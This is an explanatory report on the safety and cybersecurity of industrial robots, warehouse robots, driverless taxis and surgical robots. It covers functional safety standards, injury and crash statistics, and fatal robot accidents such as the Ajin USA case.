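# Cybersecurity weaknesses and malfunctions of AI and robots in safety-critical settings

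## What are these systems, and how do safety and security differ?

An industrial robot is a machine that moves tools or objects under the control of a computer. Artificial intelligence (AI) here means software that turns data into predictions, recommendations or decisions. Factories, hospitals, warehouses, transport companies and utilities use robots, AI or both, often combined in a single machine. Engineers call a setting safety-critical if a failure there can injure or kill someone.

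A machine can malfunction because a part wears out or a designer makes a mistake. Someone can also interfere with it deliberately, since most of these machines are now computers on a network. Safety engineers traditionally dealt with breakage and mistakes, while security specialists dealt with attacks, each with their own methods and standards. That division is awkward for a robot that works beside people, because a broken wire and a stolen password can both cause the same kind of collision.

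### The parts of a warehouse robot

A warehouse robot, for example, might have an arm on a wheeled base and fetch crates from shelves while people pick orders in the same aisles. Cameras, a laser scanner and gauges in the wheels and joints supply measurements. Perception software uses them to identify objects, such as shelves, crates and people, and locate them. Planning software selects a crate and computes a route for the base and a path for the arm. Motion control divides the path into small steps and, many times a second, compares each joint's measured position with the intended one and adjusts the current to the motors. The motors move the arm, the scene changes, and the cameras deliver new images. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, identifies this loop as the practical difference from AI on a screen, because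 physical motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

A much shorter chain runs alongside this long one. A dedicated laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, a safety controller compares that distance with a limit, and a switch cuts power to the motors when someone comes too close. The safety controller is a separate, highly reliable computer or circuit with few tasks. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, describes such chains as detection, processing and switching, and notes that the ordinary control parts of a machine are generally far more extensive than the safety-related ones. Its rule for keeping the two apart is that ordinary software must never overwrite safety-related values and safety signals always take priority. If this rule holds, the robot will still stop for a person even when its planning software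 contains undiscovered errors.

The robot uses networks in several places. Programs inside it exchange messages through middleware, software that carries data between programs. A wireless link connects the robot to a fleet manager that assigns jobs. A cloud service, running on the manufacturer's remote computers, collects logs, trains new versions of the models and sends updates back. The short safety chain works without any of these connections, but on a real machine someone has to set its distance limit, and an attacker could get in through the laptop or network connection used to do that.

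Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, are used mainly in perception and planning. They are usually neural networks, which perform a long series of multiplications and additions using millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training program runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. In the warehouse robot, one such network takes in camera pixels and outputs outlines labelled "person" or "crate", each with a score. No engineer wrote down what a person looks like, so there is no line of code to inspect when the network fails to detect a person.

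A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It can turn a spoken request for the blue crates into a list of steps for the planning software. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, notes that engineers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same request may not always produce the same steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Because one network handles perception, planning and part of motion control, there may be no intermediate list of objects for an engineer to check.

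The more a machine can do, the more ways it can go wrong. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) orders machines by capability. An attacker can target only the camera on a door lock with face recognition, but a robot that also plans, grasps, remembers and calls other software can be attacked through any of these functions. An error in the robot's perception also spreads to everything that depends on it.

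### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

*Safety of machinery* (2025), ISO's draft revision of the basic international standard on machine design, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, uses the same wording. A robot's moving arm is a hazard whenever a person can come within its reach, even if every part of the robot works perfectly. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a slow, padded arm poses much less risk than a fast one with a steel gripper, though both present the same kind of hazard. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of physical harm to people, whatever the cause. Some risk always remains, and the draft bases the acceptable level on society's current values, with the law as a minimum.

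A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately raise the risk. Stopping when a person comes too close is a safety function, but reading the label on a crate isn't, because a misread label only results in a lost parcel. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German Social Accident Insurance to the main standard on machine controls, lists what a designer must now write down for every safety function. For the warehouse robot, this would include what triggers the stop, how quickly the robot must come to a standstill, how it behaves if the power fails, and when it may restart.

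The stop puts the machine into its safe state, the condition it goes into when something is wrong. This is often a standstill without power, but an arm holding a heavy crate overhead may drop it when the motors lose power, so it also needs a mechanical brake. For this reason, IFA describes several kinds of stop. One cuts the motor's power at once, another slows the motor and then cuts the power, and a third slows the motor but keeps it powered so that it holds its position against outside forces.

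A malfunction is a machine's failure to do what its designers intended. The ISO draft lists causes including component failure, electrical interference, software errors, unintended changes in the behaviour of self-modifying AI, and cybersecurity breaches. It is clearer to reserve the word for failures that no attacker caused, because the methods for preventing and counting them do not apply to attacks. The international wording may still change. DIN, the German standards body, opened a later draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), for public comment until 14 September 2026.

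Malfunctions are caused by either random hardware faults or systematic faults. Random hardware faults occur when individual parts age or break. A relay contact may weld shut in one robot while an identical relay next to it works for another decade. Systematic faults are mistakes in the specification, design, manufacture, operation or documentation. Suppose an engineer calculated the warehouse robot's stopping distance for an empty arm. Every robot of that model will then stop too late with a full crate, and fixing this requires changing the design, not replacing parts. IFA attributes a large proportion of systematic faults to software. A learned component's failure to recognise a crouching person is also a systematic fault, since every copy of the network has the same weakness.

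### How often may a safety function fail?

Engineers cannot build a stop function that never fails, so they set a limit on how often it may fail dangerously. Functional safety is the discipline of setting and checking these limits. The limit depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. In IFA's example of a paper-cutting guillotine, the operator reaches under the blade all day, could lose a hand and has virtually no chance of dodging, so it needs the strictest limit, Performance Level e. Severity and exposure would be much the same for the warehouse robot, but a person may be able to step back from a slow arm, which would relax the limit to Performance Level d.

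ISO 13849, the standard for machine controls, uses Performance Levels from a to e. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), which correspond to Performance Levels. The last column below converts the hourly rates into years of continuous operation.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Average time to a dangerous failure |
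|---|---|---|---|
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

At the weak end of level d, a safety function fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, or about once in 114 years of constant use. The standard assumes a service life of 20 years, and a robot in constant use has about a 16 per cent chance of at least one dangerous failure of the function in that time. A company with a thousand such robots should expect about nine such failures a year. A dangerous failure means that the stop will not work when someone needs it. It can lead to injury only if someone needs the stop before the fault is found in a test or repaired.

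The arithmetic behind these numbers assumes a constant failure rate, as do the models engineers use to estimate them. A draft ISO technical report leaves users to verify that this assumption fits their system, and it does not fit a part near the end of its life. The numbers also cover only random faults, so designers must show separately that they have guarded against systematic ones. IFA warns that even the most favourable failure figures are of no benefit if somebody uses the product wrongly or in the wrong environment. Engineers calculate the rate from component data because nobody can watch one robot for a century, and they face a separate problem in proving the calculation right.

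### Security for a machine that moves

Security means protecting a system's data, software and commands against deliberate interference. CISA and its partners define it by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it is there when needed. An intruder who copies the warehouse robot's camera images violates confidentiality, which can invade the workers' privacy but does not move the robot's arm. An intruder who raises the speed limit or shifts the map by half a metre violates integrity, and the robot may then drive into someone even though every program on board runs as written. An intruder who floods the network so that a stop command arrives late violates availability.

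This is why integrity and availability matter most for a moving machine. Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity* reports a related complaint from commentators that the summary of the US government's guide to industrial security lists confidentiality first, which suits data protection, while plant operators need to put availability and safety first. Confidentiality still matters, because stolen data can help an attacker prepare a later attack, and CISA and its partners warn that a central store of operating data can help an intruder target physical equipment. Loss of availability is dangerous only in some designs. If the stop circuit carries a steady current and the robot halts when the current stops, the warehouse loses an hour of work when someone cuts the wire, but nobody is hurt.

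*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems that monitor or control physical processes and devices. The warehouse robot is OT, as are the controllers of a water works or a chemical reactor. The office computers that take customers' orders are ordinary information technology (IT). A common scheme, the Purdue model, arranges OT and IT in levels, with sensors and motors at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervision above them, and business systems at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners find predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. A VLA does not fit this pattern because it puts a network descended from language models right next to the motors, where an odd interpretation of a sentence can move the robot.

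### Faults have rates, attackers have choices

Safety engineers achieve very low failure rates with ordinary parts by duplicating them. Suppose the warehouse robot has two stop channels, each failing once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test that finds any single fault within the hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ times 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. But a voltage surge can destroy both channels together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Under ISO 13849, designers of such systems must score at least 65 out of 100 points on a list of countermeasures, such as protection against overheating and short circuits.

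An attacker who can change the settings of both channels can disable both, so the one-in-ten-billion chance of both failing by coincidence does not apply. The attacker can also choose the moment. If a person stands within reach of the arm for three minutes in every hour, a random failure has a one in twenty chance of starting in those minutes, but an intruder who can watch the camera feed can wait for them. If a thousand robots run the same software, the same method may work on all of them in one afternoon.

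Like systematic faults, and unlike random ones, attacks can't be predicted from records of how often parts such as relays wear out. A programming error has no such rate, since it is either in the software or not. If it appears only under an unusual sequence of messages, it might do no harm in twenty years of normal use, because that sequence rarely occurs by chance. An attacker who finds the error can send the sequence on purpose. Companies can still estimate how likely an attack is from what they know of intruders' motives and skills, but the estimate can be out of date the day after someone publishes the flaw.

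Feng and colleagues object to separating safety and security too sharply. They define safety to cover both random faults and attacks, because a laser pulse aimed at the robot's scanner and a reflection from a shiny floor can produce the same false reading and the same collision. They are right that the outcome can be the same, but the distinction still matters for testing. Engineers can measure how often reflections occur in the warehouse, and they can't use that measurement to predict when someone will decide to send a laser pulse.

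Standards have been slow to combine safety and security. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 warns that IT security can affect safety functions but does not otherwise cover it, and contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The ISO draft on machine design goes further by including cyber threats that can affect safety in the risk assessment, although it generally excludes illegal misuse of a machine. It treats a breach as a new way to trigger hazardous events but not as a source of new hazards, since a robot arm, for example, could already crush someone without being hacked. A designer with a complete list of hazards can therefore keep it, but has to recheck whether someone could deliberately cause the events that seemed too improbable to worry about.

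## Do AI and robots make dangerous work and transport safer?

A machine can reduce injuries in three ways. It can do the dangerous task itself, so that nobody has to stand next to a press or a radiation source. It can react faster or more steadily than a person, as when a car brakes for a child while the driver is looking at a phone. It can also warn people earlier, for instance by detecting vibration from a bearing that is about to fail. Injury records support the first two fairly well, with exceptions for both, but there is much less evidence for early warning.

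### Taking people away from the hazard

Factory robots weld, press and lift, tasks that used to burn, crush and strain people. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used injury records from individual US workplaces to test whether injuries fall where there are more of these robots. They compared commuting zones, groups of counties in which most people both live and work, by their exposure to industrial robots. Economists usually calculate this exposure from the number of robots each industry has installed and the industry's share of local workers, so a town with many car plants scores higher than one with many hotels. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that an increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much zones differ, reduces injuries by about 1.2 cases per 100 workers a year.

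In an earlier version of the paper, Gihleb and colleagues put the reduction at about 16 per cent overall and 28 per cent in manufacturing, and found no effect in sectors with little exposure to robots. This is the pattern one would expect if robots caused the decline. If local employers had simply become more careful, or had stopped reporting injuries, reported injuries should have fallen in shops and offices too. In German data that follow the same individuals over time, Gihleb and colleagues also found that the same increase in exposure made jobs 4 per cent less physically intense and reduced disability by 5 per cent. A VoxDev article on a 2025 study of Chinese cities also reports that industrial robots improved workplace safety.

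The US study measures robot exposure for a whole area, so it does not show which robots prevented which injuries. Its injury data also cover only injuries at work. In the more exposed US zones, Gihleb and colleagues found significantly more deaths related to drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems. Someone who loses a job to a robot can no longer get hurt doing it, and workplace injury records do not show what happens to that person afterwards.

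At the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England, the operator has sent Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, into areas where radiation limits how long people can stay. A worker who stays outside receives no dose from the area, so the robot reduces exposure. But no comparison of injuries with and without the robot seems to have been published, and one would be hard to make. Shielding and time limits already keep doses low, and any cancers the robot prevented would have appeared decades later in a small group of workers, some of whom would get cancer from other causes anyway.

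### The warehouse trade-off

In many of Amazon's warehouses, low wheeled robots carry shelves of goods to workers who stand at a station and pick out the items, which saves them a lot of walking. In *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024) studied how the robots affect workers' injuries, using yearly records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker had to miss days of work. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an account of the study from Greenwood's university, George Mason, gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries.

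Severe injuries were 40 per cent lower with robots, and non-severe injuries were 77 per cent higher. Suppose a warehouse had 100 injuries of each kind before it installed robots. Afterwards it would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries, so the total would rise from 200 to 237. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been nearly twice as common as non-severe ones before the robots arrived. Whether the warehouse has become safer therefore depends on how much worse one considers a severe injury than a non-severe one.

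Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in minor injuries to a faster pace of work. When workers fetch goods themselves, walking between shelves interrupts the reaching and lifting. When robots keep bringing shelves, a worker can repeat the same few movements for most of a shift, and the company can expect more items per hour. According to George Mason University, automation can raise productivity two- to four-fold. Managers set the pace through their targets, so a company could use some of the extra productivity to slow the work down.

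An injury counts as non-severe if the employer gives the worker light duties instead of time off, even though it is just as painful. If robotic warehouses have more light work to offer, some of the apparent shift from severe to minor injuries could come from how managers handle injured staff. Ruling this out would require medical records.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. They operate at Level 4, meaning that the car does all the driving without human supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human benchmarks derived from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Of the eleven crash types they compared, collisions between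 vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction.

The company has since published figures for almost four times that distance. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the results up to March 2026. Waymo's cars were in 94 per cent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have been on the same roads, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. Alvarez gives the difference in serious or fatal injury crashes as 45, which implies about three actual crashes against an expected 48, while Waymo gives it as 47. Waymo's earlier update at 170 million miles put the three reductions at 92, 83 and 82 per cent and counted crashes regardless of fault. The results have been stable, but the company collected the data, chose the benchmark and did the analysis.

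Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a study they have submitted to a journal. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. The main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different kinds of incidents. Until 2025, US rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers leave out far more. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes, and a third of crashes with injuries, go unreported.

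Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, involving several companies, they kept the 159 that certainly or possibly met this test. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas. Both mileage figures exclude motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

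The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same 50 million miles, calculated from the rates Teoh and colleagues report. A rate ratio of 0.32 means 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile. If the 95 per cent interval includes 1, the data do not show whether the crash rates differ.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
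|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | about 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | about 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | about 27 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Ran into the car ahead | 2 | about 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | about 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | about 4 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | about 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

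The overall reduction is too large to be due to chance, but the sample includes too few crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists to draw firm conclusions about those groups. Using larger and later data, Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 84 per cent fewer that injure cyclists, but the IIHS study cannot confirm these figures.

The results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent above in Austin, where the comparison includes only two Waymo crashes. Pooling the four cities could make Waymo look better than it is, because Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than the human drivers did, and people there have fewer reported crashes per mile than in the other cities. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's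 mileage there corrects for this and changes the result only slightly, from a 68 per cent reduction to 67 per cent.

Faster and steadier reactions plausibly explain much of this. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026), in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, that the cars do not get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, do not speed. The sharpest contrast in the table, for crashes into the car ahead, fits this explanation because such crashes happen when a driver looks away or follows too closely. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern across all the companies that file federal reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal.

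A car that brakes abruptly for no reason could produce the same lopsided ratio, because other drivers would keep running into it. Jang finds no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. The IIHS figures also make it less likely, since other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars no more often than they did human-driven ones, and perhaps less often.

The injury figures need more caution than the crash figures, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty and had no passengers who could be injured. Jang found that someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human drivers' crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones, but in 44 per cent of the driverless crashes when only cars with people in them were counted. Empty cars therefore account for an estimated 42 per cent of the gap. The adjustment is imperfect, since cars carrying passengers may take different routes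 at different times from empty ones, and it rests on only 80 crashes of occupied cars. The adjustment does not undermine the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often, because the overall count includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

Teoh and colleagues list further weaknesses. They judged subjectively what a reasonable person would report, and many of the accounts lack detail. The human benchmark for San Francisco covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. They also had to get Waymo's mileage from the company, because no US rule requires operators to publish it.

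Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for other companies without their mileage, and there is good reason not to assume that those rates match Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco, where Waymo had driven about a million miles and Cruise about three quarters of a million. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulations and on a test track. It reported one crash in about 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. These tests differ from running a taxi service, but the result is still a reason not to generalize from Waymo's record to all driverless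 cars.

### Emergency braking and early warnings

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, a much simpler system that also relies on fast reactions. It warns the driver of an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with the US road safety agency, estimated in 2025 that the system reduces crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those of 2021 to 2023. These figures cover warning and braking together, so they do not isolate the effect of the warning.

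Assistance of this kind works best when the driver keeps driving. Partial automation steers and controls the speed, leaving the driver to supervise, which people do badly. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising tires drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the system too much. The car may hold its lane more steadily than a person would, but the person is then slower to notice its mistakes.

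Early warning systems at work have the same weakness, because an alarm prevents an injury only if someone acts on it in time. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, is optimistic about such systems in its 2025 report *Revolutionizing health and safety*. According to AIHA's *ILO Report Highlights Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ILO expects automation and smart monitoring to reduce exposure to hazards and prevent injuries, but also to bring new risks that governments and employers must deal with proactively. The ILO based these conclusions on a review of policies and practices, interviews with informed people and existing documents, according to Safety+Health's *New tech must be carefully managed to keep workers safe*. These methods are reasonable for finding out what officials and experts expect, but they do not measure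 how many injuries a monitoring system prevents. The ILO report also covers algorithmic management, in which software assigns and supervises people's work. A company may use sensors to protect its workers while using software to speed them up, and the Amazon results suggest that such software can undo some of the protection the sensors provide.

### What the averages hide

A crash rate averaged over millions of miles mostly reflects common, minor crashes. Waymo's cars had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have roughly a one in three chance of having none. The average is also a poor guide to the risk that a software update could put the same fault into every car at once. A single event can matter more to a company than its crash rate.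 Cruise ended driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

Risk can also shift to people or places that the statistics don't cover. The warehouse robots shifted some of it from fractures to wrist injuries, and the US factory results raise the possibility that some of it moved from the workplace to the home. Driverless taxis may shift risk to other road users. Teoh and colleagues accept that an empty car benefits the population by exposing fewer people to injury, but point out that this benefit would shrink or even reverse if robotaxis put more vehicles on the road. Crashes per mile would not reveal such a change, because a fleet that halves its crash rate but drives three times as far still has more crashes than before.

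Finally, judgments of Waymo's safety depend heavily on what its cars are compared with. The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a fair picture of how people drive, but add that beating it does not make a car safe. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that being safer than humans is far too low a standard. The objection is a good one if the alternative to a robotaxi is a sober driver in a car with emergency braking, but weaker if the alternative is a city's actual mix of drivers and cars.

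Reports on Amazon's warehouses disagree about whether robotic sites are safer. A union coalition's report, quoted by OnLabor, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent more than at Amazon's other sites. Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites, both for all recordable injuries and for injuries that led to time off work. Burtch and colleagues found fewer severe injuries and more minor ones at robotic sites. These results can all be correct, since they cover different years and may define serious injuries differently. Robotic sites may also differ from the others in size, staff turnover and the goods they handle, and a simple comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the robots.

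## How do industrial and surgical robots malfunction, and who gets hurt?

Most factory robots repeat a programmed sequence of movements behind a fence. The fence protects people who stay outside it, but someone has to go in when a part jams, a tool wears out or a sensor gets dirty. Many of the workers killed by robots were doing this kind of job. A surgical patient, by contrast, is within the robot's reach for the whole operation, while a surgeon controls the instruments. Both kinds of robot can injure people even if they don't use machine learning.

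### From a fault to an injury

When a robot starts up unexpectedly, it had often only paused. For example, a welding robot may be programmed to continue only when a sensor detects that a part is in place. If dust covers the sensor, the robot stops mid-sequence. It looks switched off, but its motors still have power. When a worker goes in and wipes the sensor, it detects the part and the arm makes its next movement. Lockout is meant to prevent this. Each worker cuts the energy supply before going in and attaches a personal lock, so nobody can restore the energy until everyone has come out and removed their lock.

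Many fences have an interlock, a switch that stops the robots when someone opens the gate. The interlock doesn't help if someone has bypassed it or gets in another way. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) describes such a case at a fertiliser factory. After the robot went into service, someone added an unguarded gate to the fence, and people could squeeze through a gap without setting off any safety device. A machine operator entered while the robot still had power and accidentally activated a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against steel rollers.

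Many of a robot's sensors are designed only to track goods, but a person can set them off as easily as a box can. Sensors meant to protect people also have blind spots. A light curtain, a set of light beams across an opening, stops the robot when someone interrupts a beam. Once that person has stepped through, the beams are clear again, so a separate safeguard has to keep the robot from restarting while the person is inside.

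Communication faults matter most when a robot needs to stop. If the stop command arrives a fifth of a second late, an arm moving at one metre per second travels another 20 centimetres before it starts to brake. If the command never arrives, the robot will stop only if it was designed to halt when it loses the signal. Broken parts cause harm more directly. A gripper can drop its load, the tip of a surgical instrument can snap off inside a patient, and a broken cable can make an instrument move differently from the surgeon's hand.

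A robot in perfect condition is also dangerous if it is running the wrong program or in the wrong mode. In automatic mode it moves at production speed, while in manual mode it normally moves slowly and only while someone holds down a switch. A technician who mistakenly thinks the robot is in manual mode may stand much too close to it.

### The death at Ajin USA

On 18 June 2016, a robot crushed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker who had operated machines at Ajin USA's car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, for about three months. She died the next day. The most detailed account is *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a judge's decision from OSHRC, the US commission that hears disputes over workplace safety penalties.

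Robots at the plant welded dashboard parts in a row of gated enclosures called cells, where welding dust could stick to the sensors and cause faults. Under Ajin's written procedure, workers were to put the robots in manual mode, open the back gate, and hang their personal locks on it to keep it open. An interlock on the gate deactivated the robots when it was opened. On the day of the accident, a machine in one cell stopped. Security-camera footage shows a manager and several workers entering through the front gate without locking out the robots, followed by a supervisor. Elsea went in about a minute after the first of them. She was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor when a robot arm started up and pinned her against another machine.

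The missing safeguard was therefore the lockout. The cell had an interlock, but it only protected people if someone opened the gate and kept it open. Nothing else protected Elsea where she was working, because no light curtain guarded the front of the cell and she could not reach the sensor from there. Ajin later admitted that the robot could not have started if the workers had followed the lockout procedure. The robot may have started because someone cleared the sensor and allowed the program to continue, but camera footage cannot show which signal reached the controller.

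Skipping the lockout was normal at the plant. Managers received emails warning about it in October 2014, November 2015 and May 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered cells without locking out at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, and the supervisors who were present did nothing. A government inspector who walked through the plant in March 2016 saw nobody break the lockout rules, but workers testified that everyone had known the inspectors were there.

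The head of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, blamed Kia and Hyundai's production targets and said that Ajin, their parts supplier, appeared to have cut corners on safety to meet them (U.S. Department of Labor, 2016). OSHA also accused Ajin of failing to provide locks. The judge rejected that charge but upheld most of the others, with penalties of more than $1.3 million (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023). In the criminal case, Ajin pleaded guilty and had to pay another $1.5 million in fines and restitution.

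### The death in Goseong

In November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a technician in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check the robot's sensors before a test run, which the plant had postponed by two days because of sensor problems, according to Forkliftaction's *South Korean robot kills worker, report*. The robot gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

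The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), based on a news agency report, attributed the death to the robot's apparent failure to tell the man from a box. Police disputed this in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The head of the local investigations department said the machine was not an advanced robot with AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another officer said camera footage showed the man close to the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the robot. If so, the sensor correctly detected a box, and better box recognition would not have saved him.

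The worker had no safeguard that kept the arm still, or at least slow, while he was within its reach. Police at first thought human error was a more likely cause than a machine fault, according to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. But human error explains little, because a technician may need the power on to test a sensor. He then cannot fully lock out the machine and has to rely on a slow manual mode or a separate device that detects people. Police were still examining the machine for defects and safety problems, so these early reports do not establish whether it lacked such protection or someone had switched the protection off.

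### Deaths and injuries at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies 41 deaths. Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found them by searching the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and then reading the descriptions. In 34 of the deaths the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 of the 41 the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records include the task for 17 of these cases, and in 12 of them it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, much like the work Elsea was doing.

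There were 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 22 in the second. The share of descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 42 to 73 per cent, but Layne points out that the later descriptions were also more detailed. He also describes the first known US case, from 1979, in which a robot arm struck a car worker and carried on working, and nobody found the man for 30 minutes.

Similar accidents still happen. The Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a Japanese list of workplace deaths, records one from June 2025. A temporary worker on a welding line leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died in January 2026.

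Most injuries are much less serious. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 85 per cent involved no more than a week off work. Cuts and bruises were the most common injuries. Contact with objects or equipment caused about 58 per cent of the claims, overexertion 21 per cent, and falls, slips and trips 11 per cent, so many of these people were hurt without a robot hitting them. Six workers with permanent total disabilities accounted for about half of the $8.3 million in costs.

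Of the 158 service-sector claims in the Ohio data, 114 came from temporary employment agencies, and 98 of those involved people working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues suggest that temporary workers often lack training and don't know the workplace well. They also classify three quarters of all the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but their definition of collaboration includes applications such as welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't show how many injuries involved the newer robots designed to work beside people without a fence. For 55 per cent of the claims, the records don't show whether the robot had a cage.

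Claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues see this as possible evidence that new safety standards worked, although changes in the workforce or the machines could also have reduced claims. The period also ended in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted factory work. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

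### Surgical robots

In robotic surgery, a surgeon at a console moves hand controls, and a computer reproduces the movements with thin instruments inside the patient. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports about these machines from 2000 to 2013, taken from MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of suspected problems with medical devices. The people who filed the reports classified 8,061 as malfunctions, 1,391 as injuries and 144 as deaths, and the rest as something else or not at all.

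The table shows the main kinds of malfunction, which can overlap. In a conversion, the surgical team finishes the operation without the robot.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
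| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Video and imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

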